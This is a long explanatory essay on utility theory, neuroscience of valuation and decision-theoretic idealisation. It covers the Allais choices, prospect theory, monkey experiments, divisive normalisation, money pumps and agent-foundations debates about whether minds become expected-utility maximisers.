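Padoa-Schioppa responds to Hayden and Niv in the BJKS Podcast interview *Camillo Padoa-Schioppa*. He accepts that habits need no valuation and that people may make many decisions by heuristics. He objects to the further claims that valuation is never required and that the neural evidence for it is unconvincing. Hayden and Niv don't go as far as the first claim, since they allow that the brain can compute values. Neither side therefore defends the view that every choice involves comparing values. Padoa-Schioppa also complains that Hayden and Niv suggest neurons might signal preference but don't explain how such a signal would differ from a value signal.

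He agrees with them that finding a value signal in a brain region doesn't show that the region helps to make choices. Values also matter for attention, emotion and learning, so we would expect to find them in many regions. Showing that disrupting a region disrupts choices isn't enough either, since pulling someone's hair can make her worse at mathematics. He prefers experiments that push behaviour in a predicted direction. In the early 1990s, Daniel Salzman, William Newsome and colleagues passed a weak current through neurons that respond to movement in one direction, and monkeys then tended to judge that a pattern of dots was moving that way.

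*Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports a stimulation experiment of this kind, which Hayden and Niv's paper doesn't discuss. Stimulation shifted monkeys' choices towards the juice with the wider range of values, as the researchers had predicted. If the cells merely reflected attention or arousal that resulted from a choice, exciting them shouldn't have shifted choices in this way. The experiment therefore supports the limited descriptive claim that, when monkeys choose between familiar juices, OFC signals representing each juice's value help determine the choice.

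But the same experiment shows why these signals are not a common currency. It relied on offer value cells adjusting their firing to the range of values in a session. In the earlier example, where juice A was worth up to 10 and juice B up to 4, an offer of A worth 5 produces 10 spikes per second, and an offer of B worth 4 produces 20. If the brain simply compared firing rates, it would choose B, although A is worth more to the monkey. To choose correctly, it must give more weight to spikes from the cells for A. So if the monkey has a common currency, it depends on how other neurons weight these signals, and researchers can't read it from the offer value cells alone.

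## Why do choices break the axioms, and do neural signals break them too?

A brain could compute a value for every option and still make choices that no utility function fits. It might combine prizes and probabilities in a way that violates the independence axiom, or its signals might be too noisy for it to compare values reliably. Experiments with people and monkeys provide evidence of both.

### The Allais choices

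Allais challenged the independence axiom with two pairs of lotteries. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets at random.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because they don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain. Many of the same people prefer L3 to L4. They will probably win nothing either way, so an extra 1% risk seems worth taking for a better prize.

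No utility function fits both preferences. If a woman who maximises expected utility prefers L2 to L1, then

u(2,400) > 0.01u(0) + 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400).

Subtracting 0.66u(2,400) from both sides gives

0.34u(2,400) > 0.01u(0) + 0.33u(2,500).

If she also prefers L3 to L4, then

0.67u(0) + 0.33u(2,500) > 0.34u(2,400) + 0.66u(0).

Subtracting 0.66u(0) from both sides gives

0.01u(0) + 0.33u(2,500) > 0.34u(2,400).

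This contradicts the earlier result. The contradiction doesn't depend on the shape of her utility function, so it remains even if she is very cautious or cares little about the extra $100.

The table shows why the independence axiom rules out this pattern. Tickets 35–100 pay the same in L1 as in L2, and the same in L3 as in L4, so they shouldn't affect either choice. Without that column, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 is identical to L4. Some theorists avoid the contradiction by counting regret at losing a sure $2,400 as part of the outcome. But if the outcomes are only sums of money, the two preferences violate the axiom.

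### What prospect theory keeps

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory in 1979 partly to explain such choices. In a later version, called cumulative prospect theory, the value of a gamble with three possible prizes, the lowest of which has a utility of zero, is

V = w(p₃) × u(best prize) + [w(p₂ + p₃) − w(p₃)] × u(middle prize).

Here p₃ is the chance of the best prize, p₂ the chance of the middle prize, and the function w turns probabilities into weights. If w leaves every probability unchanged, V is the expected utility.

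To see how this produces the Allais choices, suppose each extra dollar adds the same utility, and w(0.33) = 0.34, w(0.34) = 0.35, w(0.99) = 0.95 and w(1) = 1. These weights are invented, but all are fairly close to the true probabilities.

| Lottery | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.34 × 2,500 + (0.95 − 0.34) × 2,400 | 2,314 |
| L2 | 1 × 2,400 | 2,400 |
| L3 | 0.34 × 2,500 | 850 |
| L4 | 0.35 × 2,400 | 840 |

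L2 now beats L1, and L3 beats L4, because the difference between a 99% chance and certainty counts as five percentage points, while the difference between 33% and 34% counts as only one. With undistorted probabilities, L1 would be worth 2,409 and L3 825, so someone who cared only about the average prize would choose L1 and L3.

Prospect theory keeps much of the standard theory. It still has a utility function for outcomes and gives every gamble a single number, so preferences remain complete and transitive. Grabenhorst and colleagues note that it also keeps the continuity axiom but requires only a weaker form of independence.

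The change does affect how we measure utility. We assigned the radio a utility of 0.7 because the woman was indifferent between it and a 70% chance of the bicycle. If she distorts probabilities, the radio's utility is w(0.7), which could be 0.6 or 0.8. She may have a utility function for prizes, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would give the wrong one.

### Testing independence in monkeys

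In most human experiments, each person answers only a few questions, often only once, so a real violation is hard to tell from a careless answer. Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, tested three male rhesus macaques that made thousands of choices and drank what they won. Each gamble set the chances of winning 0, 0.25 or 0.5 ml of juice or water. The monkeys learned to read these chances from bars on a screen over more than 10,000 practice trials.

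Half the tests, called common consequence tests, used Allais's design. Suppose option A gives 0.25 ml for certain, while option B gives a 30% chance of 0.5 ml, a 50% chance of 0.25 ml and a 20% chance of nothing. The researchers would then replace a 50% chance of 0.25 ml in both options with nothing. A becomes option C, a 50% chance of 0.25 ml, and B becomes option D, a 30% chance of 0.5 ml. A monkey that prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. In the other half, called common ratio tests, the researchers multiplied the chance of every prize by the same fraction.

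Each monkey took 18 tests of each kind. The monkeys significantly reversed a preference in only 9 of the 108 tests, and one monkey made eight of those reversals. Smaller changes were more common. In 50 tests, the monkeys' tendency to choose the safer option shifted significantly, even if their overall preference stayed the same.

Not all of these shifts violate the axiom. Halving the chance of every prize halves the difference in expected utility between the options, so a monkey whose choices are somewhat random will choose less consistently. This could explain some of the shifts in the common ratio tests, but not those in the common consequence tests, which leave the difference in expected utility unchanged. The researchers found significant shifts in 22 of the 54 common consequence tests. Of these, 17 were in the opposite direction from Allais's, with the monkeys more inclined to play safe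 when choosing between C and D than between A and B.

The researchers fitted three models to the choices. The table gives each model's score on a standard measure that penalises extra adjustable parameters. Lower scores are better.

| Monkey | Average amount of juice | Expected utility | Cumulative prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 204.4 | 149.5 | 140.5 |
| B | 144.8 | 118.7 | 114.4 |
| C | 216.8 | 115.6 | 110.4 |

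Prospect theory did best for every monkey, but most of the improvement came from adding a utility function, and distorting the probabilities as well helped much less. On gambles left out of the fitting, prospect theory beat expected utility theory for two monkeys and did about equally well for the third. Expected utility theory is therefore a reasonable approximation to these monkeys' choices, although it can't produce any of the shifts in the common consequence tests.

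The monkeys' weights also differed from the invented ones that produced the Allais choices. Their weighting curves were S-shaped, so a change in probability mattered most in the middle of the range and little near certainty. A monkey with such a curve hardly minds a small risk of missing an otherwise certain prize, which helps explain why most of the shifts were in the opposite direction.

The direction of a shift also depended on the exact probabilities, and human experiments have found shifts in both directions. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues used the monkeys' results to predict the direction in 39 human experiments and were right about 32 (82%). Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 67% of the time. This suggests that people and monkeys share some way of handling probability, but the researchers had to extrapolate to gambles the monkeys had never seen.

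Distorted probabilities could make the utility curves that Stauffer and colleagues compared with dopamine signals inaccurate. They built those curves from even-chance gambles, assuming that monkeys give a 50% chance a weight of 0.5. The functions fitted by Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues give it a weight of about 0.81 for monkey A, 0.50 for monkey B and 0.63 for monkey C. The assumption would be almost exactly right for monkey B, but it would badly distort the curve for monkey A.

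### Do neurons distort probabilities too?

The amygdala recordings tested only the continuity axiom, so they don't show whether neural signals violate independence. A more direct approach is to fit a utility function and a weighting function to the activity of individual neurons.

A team led by Hiroshi Yamada did this in 2022 with monkeys that looked at lotteries without choosing between them. The researchers recorded from four regions involved in reward, two in the OFC and two in the striatum. Many neurons responded as if they multiplied the utility of the prize by a distorted probability. The fitted curves varied widely between neurons, but a model that pooled the neurons' signals reproduced the risk attitudes and probability weighting seen in the monkeys' choices.

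These results suggest that neural value signals violate the independence axiom in much the same way as choices do. This supports the view that the brain represents how much a gamble is worth, since the signals follow the animal's actual preferences even where those preferences depart from expected utility theory. But it also means that the neurons do not represent expected utility.

### Dividing by the alternatives

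Choices can also depend on options that a person doesn't want. In *How does value distract?*, Summerfield and Dumbalska (2020) imagine a restaurant customer who switches from white wine to red when the waiter also offers rosé, although she never considers ordering it. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the relative preference between two options to stay the same whatever else is available. This principle is distinct from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

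Divisive normalisation is one proposed explanation. Neuroscientists know it from the visual system, where a bright light reduces the response to dimmer lights nearby. Applied to value, it means that a neuron's response to option i is

Rᵢ = vᵢ / (σ + Σvⱼ),

where vᵢ is the option's value, σ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the options, including i itself.

Suppose two options are worth 10 and 8, and σ is 2. The neurons divide each value by 2 + 10 + 8 = 20. If a third option worth 6 becomes available, they divide by 26.

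| Value of option | Response with two options | Response with three options |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.385 |
| 8 | 0.400 | 0.308 |
| 6 | – | 0.231 |
| Gap between the best two | 0.100 | 0.077 |

The best option still produces the largest response, so a brain without noise would always choose it. But if each response varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the response to the option worth 8 will exceed the response to the option worth 10 about 24% of the time when there are two options and about 29% when there are three. The third option makes mistakes more likely without changing how the options rank.

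Normalisation can change the ranking if it happens before the brain combines an option's features. Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Normalization*, propose that people compare options two at a time on each feature, and divide each option's score by the sum of the two scores. Imagine someone rating three flats:

| Flat | Location | Size | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
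| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

When she compares A with B, A gets 3/5 + 2/3 + 1/4 = 1.52 and B gets 2/5 + 1/3 + 3/4 = 1.48, so she prefers A. By the same arithmetic, she prefers B to C and C to A. Her preferences are circular, like the committee's, even though there is no noise and her ratings never change.

### Does a third option really matter?

The neuroscientists Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher reported behavioural evidence for divisive normalisation in 2013. *Choice Set Effects* (Dean, 2022) describes the human part of their study, in which 40 people bid for snacks, showing how much they valued each one, and then chose between them. When the third snack in a choice was more valuable, people were less likely to choose the better of the other two. Monkeys choosing between juices showed an even stronger effect.

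In 2014 Bolton Chau and colleagues reported the opposite effect: a better third option made people more accurate when choosing between gambles. They explained this with a model in which competing options inhibit each other. A valuable third option increases the inhibition, which reduces the influence of random noise.

In *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* (2018), Gluth, Spektor and Rieskamp tried to resolve the disagreement with four experiments on 147 people. They used Chau's task, in which coloured rectangles represented gambles. On some trials a third rectangle appeared, and after a tenth of a second the participants learned that they couldn't choose it. Most participants then had 1.5 seconds to choose between the other two.

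Neither effect appeared reliably. When people chose one of the two available gambles, the value of the third generally didn't affect how often they chose the better one. But when the third gamble was valuable, people took longer to decide, and they more often ran out of time or tried to choose it even though it was unavailable. In a group with six seconds to decide, merely showing the third gamble no longer reduced accuracy. Eye-tracking showed that people looked longer at the third gamble when it was more valuable, and this accounted for the effect on their accuracy. Gluth and colleagues concluded that valuable options capture attention, which leaves less time to compare the others.

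Because this task differed from the snack task, Gluth and other colleagues later repeated the snack experiment itself. They registered their plans in advance, consulted the original researchers and tested over 100 people, and Summerfield and Dumbalska praise their care. The value of the third snack had no effect on accuracy, although a better third snack again slowed people down.

The original team replied that normalisation does influence such choices. In response, the replicators refitted the normalisation model without assuming that its effect must run in the predicted direction. With this fit, very few people in their eye-tracking experiment showed an effect in that direction.

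The monkey results are harder to explain by attention. Summerfield and Dumbalska point out that the monkeys responded about ten times as fast as people, yet the third option affected them more. In later human data from three sites, *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* (2020) reports both harmful and helpful effects. *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* (2023) found that stimulating part of the parietal cortex, near the top and back of the brain, disrupted the harmful effect. This fits the idea that normalisation happens there, but the parietal cortex also helps to direct attention.

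It is less clear that the brain normalises values in the regions thought to compute them. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's offer value cells responded to a juice in the same way whatever the alternative. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) reports that divisive normalisation gives a poor account of how people learn values, and that evidence for it in the brain's valuation system is scant. But *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* (2018) reports normalised signals in one such region, although they depended on the kind of choice.

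It is therefore well established that neurons perform divisive normalisation, but not that it explains inconsistent choices in general. Even if it occurs whenever people choose, the simple version explains only why they make more mistakes. It can't explain the Allais choices, because each involves just two lotteries, and dividing both values by the same number never reverses their order.

### Adjusting to the range

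Neurons in the OFC adjust to context in another way. They spread their firing rates over the range of values currently on offer, which is the property that Ballesta and colleagues exploited when they stimulated monkeys' brains. In a simple version, the response to an option worth v is

R = (v − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai explain that this is useful because the same person may choose between ice creams one day and cars the next. If her neurons used one fixed scale for both, every ice cream would produce almost the same response. In monkeys, some of the adjustment happens from one trial to the next, but complete adjustment seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials.

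Suppose two options are worth 8 and 6. If values range from 0 to 10, the responses are 0.8 and 0.6. If the range widens to 0 to 20, they become 0.4 and 0.3. The smaller gap makes errors more likely, but the order stays the same. The formula subtracts the same number from every value and divides by the same positive number, so it changes only the zero and the unit of the scale. Both are arbitrary in von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, so this kind of adaptation doesn't violate any of their axioms.

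Neurons can adapt to different goods separately, as the offer value cells for two juices do. If the rest of the brain doesn't fully correct for the difference in adaptation, the exchange rate between the goods will change with the context.

Range adaptation may also affect loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Suppose a woman has recently seen gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20. If her neurons adapt to each range separately, a $10 gain produces a response of 0.25 and a $10 loss produces one of 0.5. Unless her brain corrects for this difference, she would refuse an even chance of winning or losing $10, though she would be indifferent if the ranges were equal. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* (2024) links range adaptation in the OFC to such changes in loss aversion.

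Context can also distort values while people learn them. In two experiments in *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* (2025), 98 people learned the values of three options and then estimated them. They gave lower estimates for the two better options when the third was relatively valuable. They made these estimates before choosing, so competition during the choice can't have caused the distortion.

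Some effects of context fit none of these formulas. *Irrational choices via a curvilinear representational geometry for value* (2024) reports better choices when a decoy was more valuable, the opposite of what divisive normalisation predicts. Range adaptation could produce this effect. If the best two options are worth 10 and 8, raising the decoy's value from 4 to 6 widens the gap between the responses to those two options from 0.33 to 0.5. But range adaptation usually takes place over blocks of trials, and these effects occurred within a single trial. The researchers instead attribute them to the curved way a population of neurons represented value.

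### Making the best of a noisy brain

The efficient coding hypothesis, which came from research on perception, is one explanation for why irrelevant options and past experience affect the brain's signals. A neuron can fire only so fast, and its firing rate varies randomly, so it can reliably distinguish only a limited number of values. The brain should therefore devote most of its precision to the values it encounters most often.

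Suppose values run from 0 to 100 and a brain has ten distinguishable levels of response. It could spread them evenly, with each level covering 10 units of value, but then it could not tell an option worth 42 from one worth 48. Or it could devote eight levels to values between 40 and 60, one to everything below 40, and one to everything above 60. It could then distinguish 42 from 48 but not 5 from 35.

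Suppose the brain guesses whenever two options produce the same response. Suppose also that both options' values fall randomly between 40 and 60 in 90% of choices, and between 0 and 40 in the other 10%.

| Type of choice | Errors with evenly spread levels | Errors with concentrated levels |
|---|---|---|
| Both values between 40 and 60 | 25% | 6% |
| Both values between 0 and 40 | 12.5% | 50% |
| All choices | 24% | 11% |

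The concentrated scheme more than halves total errors, even though it leaves the brain guessing when both options are poor. An observer who saw only those guesses might conclude that the brain was badly designed, when it was making good use of limited resources. Webb, Glimcher and Louie (2013) similarly argue in *Rationalizing Context-Dependent Preferences* that divisive normalisation produces as few errors as possible given the limits on neurons, although it also makes choices depend on the other options available.

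Two studies support this account. *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* (2018) found that monkeys' choices were more sensitive to differences in value when recent rewards had varied less. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people chose between a lottery and a sure amount. They chose less precisely when the amounts came from a wider range, though precision fell by less than the range grew.

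Noise can also change people's apparent attitude to risk. Suppose a woman usually sees amounts that average $20 and, because her perception is noisy, estimates any amount as halfway between its true value and $20. She perceives $40 as $30 and $15 as $17.50. Offered a choice between a 50% chance of $40 and a sure $15, she compares half of $30, which is $15, with $17.50 and takes the sure amount. An economist might conclude that she values each extra dollar less than the last, but in this example she values every dollar equally and misjudges the amounts.

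*Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference* (2026) reports evidence for such an effect. In earlier work by the same group, people whose parietal cortex represented amounts more noisily relied more on their prior expectations and were, on average, more risk-averse. The new study links trial-to-trial changes in a person's choices to changes in that noise. If this is right, part of what economists measure as the curve of a utility function may come from perception rather than from what people want.

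However, an adaptive brain isn't necessarily an efficient one, as Kurtz-David, Louie and colleagues (2023) report in *Choosers Adapt Value Coding to the Environment, But Do Not Attain Efficiency*. Efficiency also depends on whether the goal is to make the fewest errors or to get the most value. Suppose that, in the example with ten levels, choices between poor options rise slightly to 15% of the total. The concentrated scheme still produces fewer errors than the even scheme, 13% compared with 23%. But its errors are larger, so it loses an average of 1.04 units of value per choice, compared with 0.77 for the even scheme.

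Efficient coding also has trouble explaining why people stand by some of their violations. Someone who confuses 42 with 48 would presumably want to correct the mistake if she noticed it. But many people who make the Allais choices still think them reasonable after reading the whole table for as long as they like, and can explain why certainty matters to them. Noise might affect how they perceive the probabilities, but it doesn't explain why they still endorse their choices.

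The hypothesis also assumes that options have values for the brain to encode. In the example, we could count errors only because we had already assigned each option a number from 0 to 100. To call a real person's choice an error, a researcher likewise needs some standard for what the options are worth to that person, such as their earlier bids or the average of their choices. If there is such a standard, the brain's signals are an imperfect representation of the person's utility function, not the function itself. Without one, we can still say that the person's choices are inconsistent, but not which of them are mistakes.

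## What kind of idealisation could a utility function be?

No utility function exactly fits a person whose choices break the axioms, but many theorists would still call one an idealisation of her preferences. They could mean any of three things:

- Simplification: the function leaves out disturbing factors, such as noise or tiredness, and describes what remains.
- Limit: her choices would come closer and closer to fitting the function if she had more time, memory and computing power.
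- Standard: her choices ought to fit a utility function, whether or not they ever do.

An example adapted from *The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026) shows that different evidence counts against each claim. Nora is looking for a flat and cares about its size, the commute and how close it is to nature. She has found three with the same rent.

| Flat | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Medium | Close |
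| Mid-sized | Short | Far |
| Large | Long | Medium distance |

She compares two flats at a time and prefers the one that is better on more features. The mid-sized flat beats the small one on size and commute. The large flat beats the mid-sized one on size and nature. But the small flat beats the large one on commute and nature, so her preferences are circular.

### Leaving out disturbances

Physicists often assume that planes have no friction or that fluids can't be compressed. Such a simplification works if the omitted factor makes little difference to the result, but not if that factor produces what we want to explain. A utility function for Nora might correctly predict that she would choose the larger of two otherwise identical flats. But it can't explain why her preferences are circular, because it leaves out the counting rule that causes this.

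Weatherson, in *The End of Decision Theory*, defends decision theory as a simplification. He thinks it describes how an idealised decider actually decides, which helps explain how real people behave when their differences from the ideal are small enough to ignore. He denies that its purpose is to improve our decisions. He thinks we shouldn't imitate ideal deciders, because much of what they do makes sense only because they differ from us.

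Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, gives the example of David, who is buying a can of chickpeas. No two cans are exactly alike. One is slightly easier to reach, and another has a less faded label and so is probably fresher. One of them presumably has the highest expected utility, and a decider who could calculate instantly and effortlessly would take it. But suppose the best can is worth a tenth of a cent more to David than the nearest one, and finding it would take a minute that he values at 20 cents. If he tries to maximise expected utility, he ends up worse off. He should take the nearest undamaged can and assume it is safe, although he knows that a few such cans are not. He should still open a carton of eggs to check them, because cracks are more common and easy to see.

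One could reply that David should include the effort of searching in his calculation. But working out how much searching is worthwhile also takes effort, as does working out whether to work that out, and so on without end. Weatherson answers that David doesn't need to do any of these calculations, only to have habits that lead him to act in line with the best policy for someone with his limitations.

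### Approaching a limit

If a utility function is a limit, people's choices should become more consistent when they have more time, better information or more practice. Decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, shows how this could happen. Kaj Sotala's 2010 post on the forum Less Wrong, *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, summarises the theory with two options whose payoffs depend on which of two events occurs. The payoffs below are his, and the probabilities are added here.

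| Option | Event 1 (60%) | Event 2 (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | −200 | 40 |
| B | −500 | 500 | −100 |

In a simplified version of the theory, the person thinks about one event at a time, and 60% of her thoughts are about event 1. Each thought about event 1 moves her towards A, and each thought about event 2 moves her equally far towards B, since the payoffs differ by 700 either way. She chooses an option once it leads by a set number of thoughts. If a lead of one is enough, she chooses A 60% of the time. If she needs a lead of three, she chooses A 77% of the time, and with a lead of ten, 98%. Her choices fit expected utility theory more closely when she deliberates more.

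Nora's circle is different because it comes from a rule, not noise, so counting advantages more carefully won't remove it. She could escape by weighing the features against one another, but this would support the claim that a particular utility function is her limit only if she reached the same ranking however she made the comparison. If she ranked the small flat first after a tiring commute and the large one first after a week at home, and further thought didn't settle which she preferred, her preferences would not be approaching any single function. People who stand by their Allais choices after careful study are also evidence against the claim that everyone approaches such a limit.

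It also matters which limitations we imagine removing. Expected utility theory gives its ideal agent unlimited computing power but limited information. If she had unlimited information too, she would know what each act leads to and wouldn't need credences. Weatherson borrows a thought experiment from the economist John Conlisk, who imagined Martian economists making the opposite choice. Their ideal agents know every observable fact but can't always work out what follows from them. Such an agent might know the distance between every pair of towns on her route and still not know the shortest way round.

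Even someone who would reach the ideal in the limit may do badly by imitating it before she gets there. Weatherson imagines a prize for correctly saying whether a sentence is a logical truth, and a computer that will give the answer for a small fee. Suppose the prize is $100 and the fee is $5. An ideal reasoner would announce the answer without paying. Someone who has no idea wins $50 on average if she guesses, but is sure of $95 if she pays. As her logic improves, she should keep paying until her chance of being right unaided exceeds 95%, and only then do what the ideal reasoner does.

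Some parts of the ideal may never be achievable. The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* points out that an ideal agent would remember what she ate on every day of her life, and that some of the calculations the theory requires are intractable for anyone with limited resources. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) still defends the ideal as an upper bound on how well anyone could do, which researchers can use to measure the value of information. For example, suppose the best possible decisions in an experiment would earn $6 without a chart and $10 with it, and people who see the chart earn $7. The chart is worth up to $4, and people who see it earn $3 less than they could. But this works because the researchers set the payoffs, so it doesn't require the participants to have utility functions of their own.

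### A standard and a money pump

If a utility function is a standard, people don't disprove it by violating it, just as the fact that people lie doesn't make lying right. The standard would be doubtful if nobody could meet it, if careful people had good reasons to reject it, or if meeting it didn't benefit people in their own view.

The money pump is the best-known argument that Nora ought to make her preferences transitive. If each swap is worth more than €10 to her, an estate agent can charge her €10 to move from the small flat to the mid-sized one, €10 more to move to the large one, and another €10 to move back to the small one, which leaves her €30 poorer.

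In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that money pumps of this general kind support the completeness, transitivity and independence axioms. For continuity, he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump.

The simple version assumes that Nora doesn't look ahead. Suppose she knows that the three offers are coming, and that the agent will stop as soon as she refuses one. She can then reason backwards: if she accepted the second offer and took the large flat, she would later swap it for the small one and end up where she started, €30 poorer. If she refuses the second offer, she keeps the mid-sized flat and has paid only €10. She prefers that, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. Her preferences are still circular, but she ends up with a flat she likes better than the one she started with, even after paying for it.

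In *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz design a pump to catch people who do look ahead. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points out that even pumps of this kind rely on the further assumption that at each step the person considers only what she can still get, as if she had no past. Nora could instead make a plan and stick to it, or refuse to pay for any flat she has already given up. Gustafsson rejects this way out. Still, the argument seems to give Nora a reason not to let the agent exploit her, but it needs the further assumption to show that she must change her preferences.

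It is also not always clear when someone has lost anything. In a discussion under *Against utility functions*, a 2014 post on Less Wrong, one commenter objected that the argument seems compelling because its examples treat money as the only thing people care about. That assumption is fair for a betting office, but someone who wants an orange after eating an apple, and an apple after eating an orange, isn't harmed by her preferences. Another commenter compared her to a robot car designed to drive as far as possible, which seeks fuel when its tank is empty and not when it is full, though its goal never changes. But someone who kept paying to swap an apple for an orange and back, without ever eating either, would be worse off.

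### Exact numbers for inexact preferences

*Idealisations in normative models* (2013) argues that the so-called norms of rationality are very often only simplifications that make theorists' work easier, like the assumption that fluids can't be compressed, rather than standards people should meet. The completeness axiom is a plausible example, since many people's attitudes aren't precise enough to compare every pair of options.

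Thoma describes several ways attitudes can be fuzzy. One is that people want vague things. Suppose Nora only wants her flat to be tasteful, and looks at a long row of flats that differ only in their fixtures. The first is full of ornate golden door handles, and each flat after it has one fewer. Removing one door handle can't make a tacky flat tasteful, so she is indifferent between neighbouring flats. But she clearly prefers the last flat to the first, so her preferences violate transitivity. To obey the axiom, she would have to prefer some flat to its neighbour even though she finds them equally tasteful.

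People may also have no exact view about how much of one good thing they would trade for another. Suppose Nora would give up somewhere between 1 and 2 square metres of space to save a minute of commuting, and can't be more specific. She is choosing between a flat of 40 square metres with a 20-minute commute and a larger one with a 35-minute commute. To make up for the extra 15 minutes, she would need 15 to 30 more square metres. She therefore prefers the nearer flat if the other is smaller than 55 square metres, and the more distant flat if it is larger than 70. Between those sizes, her attitudes don't determine which she prefers.

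Being undecided is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent when the distant flat had 60 square metres, one more square metre would make her prefer it, but at 61 she is still undecided. We can represent her preferences with a family of utility functions, one for each exchange rate from 1 to 2. She prefers one flat to another only if every function in the family ranks it higher.

An economist who wants a single function might use the middle rate of 1.5, which makes the distant flat better if it is larger than 62.5 square metres. This choice of rate doesn't affect the prediction that Nora would take a distant flat of 80 square metres, since every function in the family ranks that flat higher. Thoma allows that precision may be an acceptable idealisation for many descriptive and explanatory purposes. But if Nora took a distant flat of 60 square metres, the economist's function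 would imply that she had made a mistake. Nothing in her own attitudes favours the nearer flat, and the function ranks it higher only because it attributes to her an exact exchange rate that she doesn't have.

It doesn't help to say that Nora ought to have an exchange rate. Thoma accepts for the sake of argument that rationality requires precise preferences, but she calls it the "precision fallacy" to conclude from this that we can measure precisely what is good for people by their own lights. The theory requires Nora to settle on some exchange rate, but neither the theory nor her attitudes determine which one. Until she settles on one, there may be no fact about which of the two flats is better for her. Even afterwards, she may have picked a rate arbitrarily, just to keep her choices consistent, while her underlying desires remain as vague as before.

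The same is true of attitudes to risk. Someone who makes the Allais choices can become consistent by playing safe both times or taking the risk both times. Thoma suspects that there is often no psychological fact about which of these better reflects the person's attitude. If so, we can't always work out a single answer to what people would prefer if they made no mistakes.

Defenders of completeness can try another money pump. Suppose Nora holds the distant flat of 61 square metres. She has no preference between that and the nearer flat, so she may agree to swap. She also has no preference between the nearer flat and a distant one of 60 square metres, so she may agree to swap again. She then has a flat that is a square metre smaller than her first but otherwise identical. Her circular preferences led her to accept every offer, but nothing compels her to make either of these swaps. She can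 avoid the loss, while leaving her preferences incomplete, by never accepting something worse than what she has already given up.

### The debate in agent foundations

Agent foundations studies what agents are in general, largely because its researchers want to understand advanced AI. The *Values* page of an agent-foundations wiki calls a utility function the usual way to represent what an agent is trying to achieve, but adds that most people in the field consider it an idealisation. Most things we might call agents have some other representation of their values, and what that could be is an open problem. The weakest candidate is a bare ranking of states of the world, which isn't enough for choices that involve risk.

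The forum post *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* questions whether every intelligent mind would come to maximise expected utility as it became smarter. It compares von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to physics on a frictionless plane, and suggests that people and AI systems may act like maximisers partly because they have taken the theory as a role model. If so, the fact that people become more consistent after studying decision theory isn't good evidence that the theory describes a limit all minds approach, because they might have become equally good at imitating something else.

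The post tentatively gives an economy as an example of an alternative, since an economy can become more capable over time without a fixed utility function. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal wealth and so equal influence over what their town builds. If a flood becomes possible, Ann spends her money preparing for it, and Ben then has more say over what the town builds if no flood comes. The possibility of a flood has changed what the town prefers to build if no flood comes, which violates the independence axiom.

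*Against utility functions*, a post on the forum, recommends that people stop using utility functions in discussions of human ethics. Its author worries about readers who believe they know their own utility function and then draw bizarre conclusions about what to do. A commenter replied that we can't define ideal rationality without utility functions. But he agreed that having the wrong values is often worse than being irrational, so people shouldn't try to act as if they had utility functions until they know how to find the right ones.

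The post's author also objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has hidden assumptions, such as that people know exact probabilities and can calculate utilities in time to act. Another commenter correctly answered that the theorem doesn't make these assumptions, which apply only to an agent who calculates explicitly. But the theory is still just as hard to put into practice. The author's other complaint was that the theorem treats life as a single plan made at the beginning of time. Mathematically, one can always replace a series of decisions with one choice among complete plans. But if a person faces ten yes-or-no decisions and learns the answer to one yes-or-no question between each decision and the next, a complete plan must cover 1,023 situations. There are 2 to the power of 1,023 such plans, a number with more than 300 digits.

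Sotala doesn't deny that an "insanely complex" utility function could model a person's preferences, but he asks which model is most useful and least likely to mislead. He thinks utility functions suit AI systems that we want to be predictable and to have stable preferences, but not people, whose preferences change and whose attention wanders. He considers even decision field theory too simple, because it assumes that a given outcome is always worth the same to a person. Some commenters defended utility functions on the grounds that economists correctly predict that people buy less of something when its price rises, and that more realistic theories may not improve such predictions enough to justify the extra complexity. Sotala accepted that utility functions can be useful in some situations, as long as people remember that they are simplifications.

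A commenter called timtyler replied that any model that predicts what a person will do can be turned into a utility model. The utility model assigns 1 to the predicted action and 0 to every other action, and the person chooses the action with the highest utility. The result is only slightly more complex than the simplest possible model of that person. He argued that this gives us a common framework for comparing very different agents, such as people and machines.

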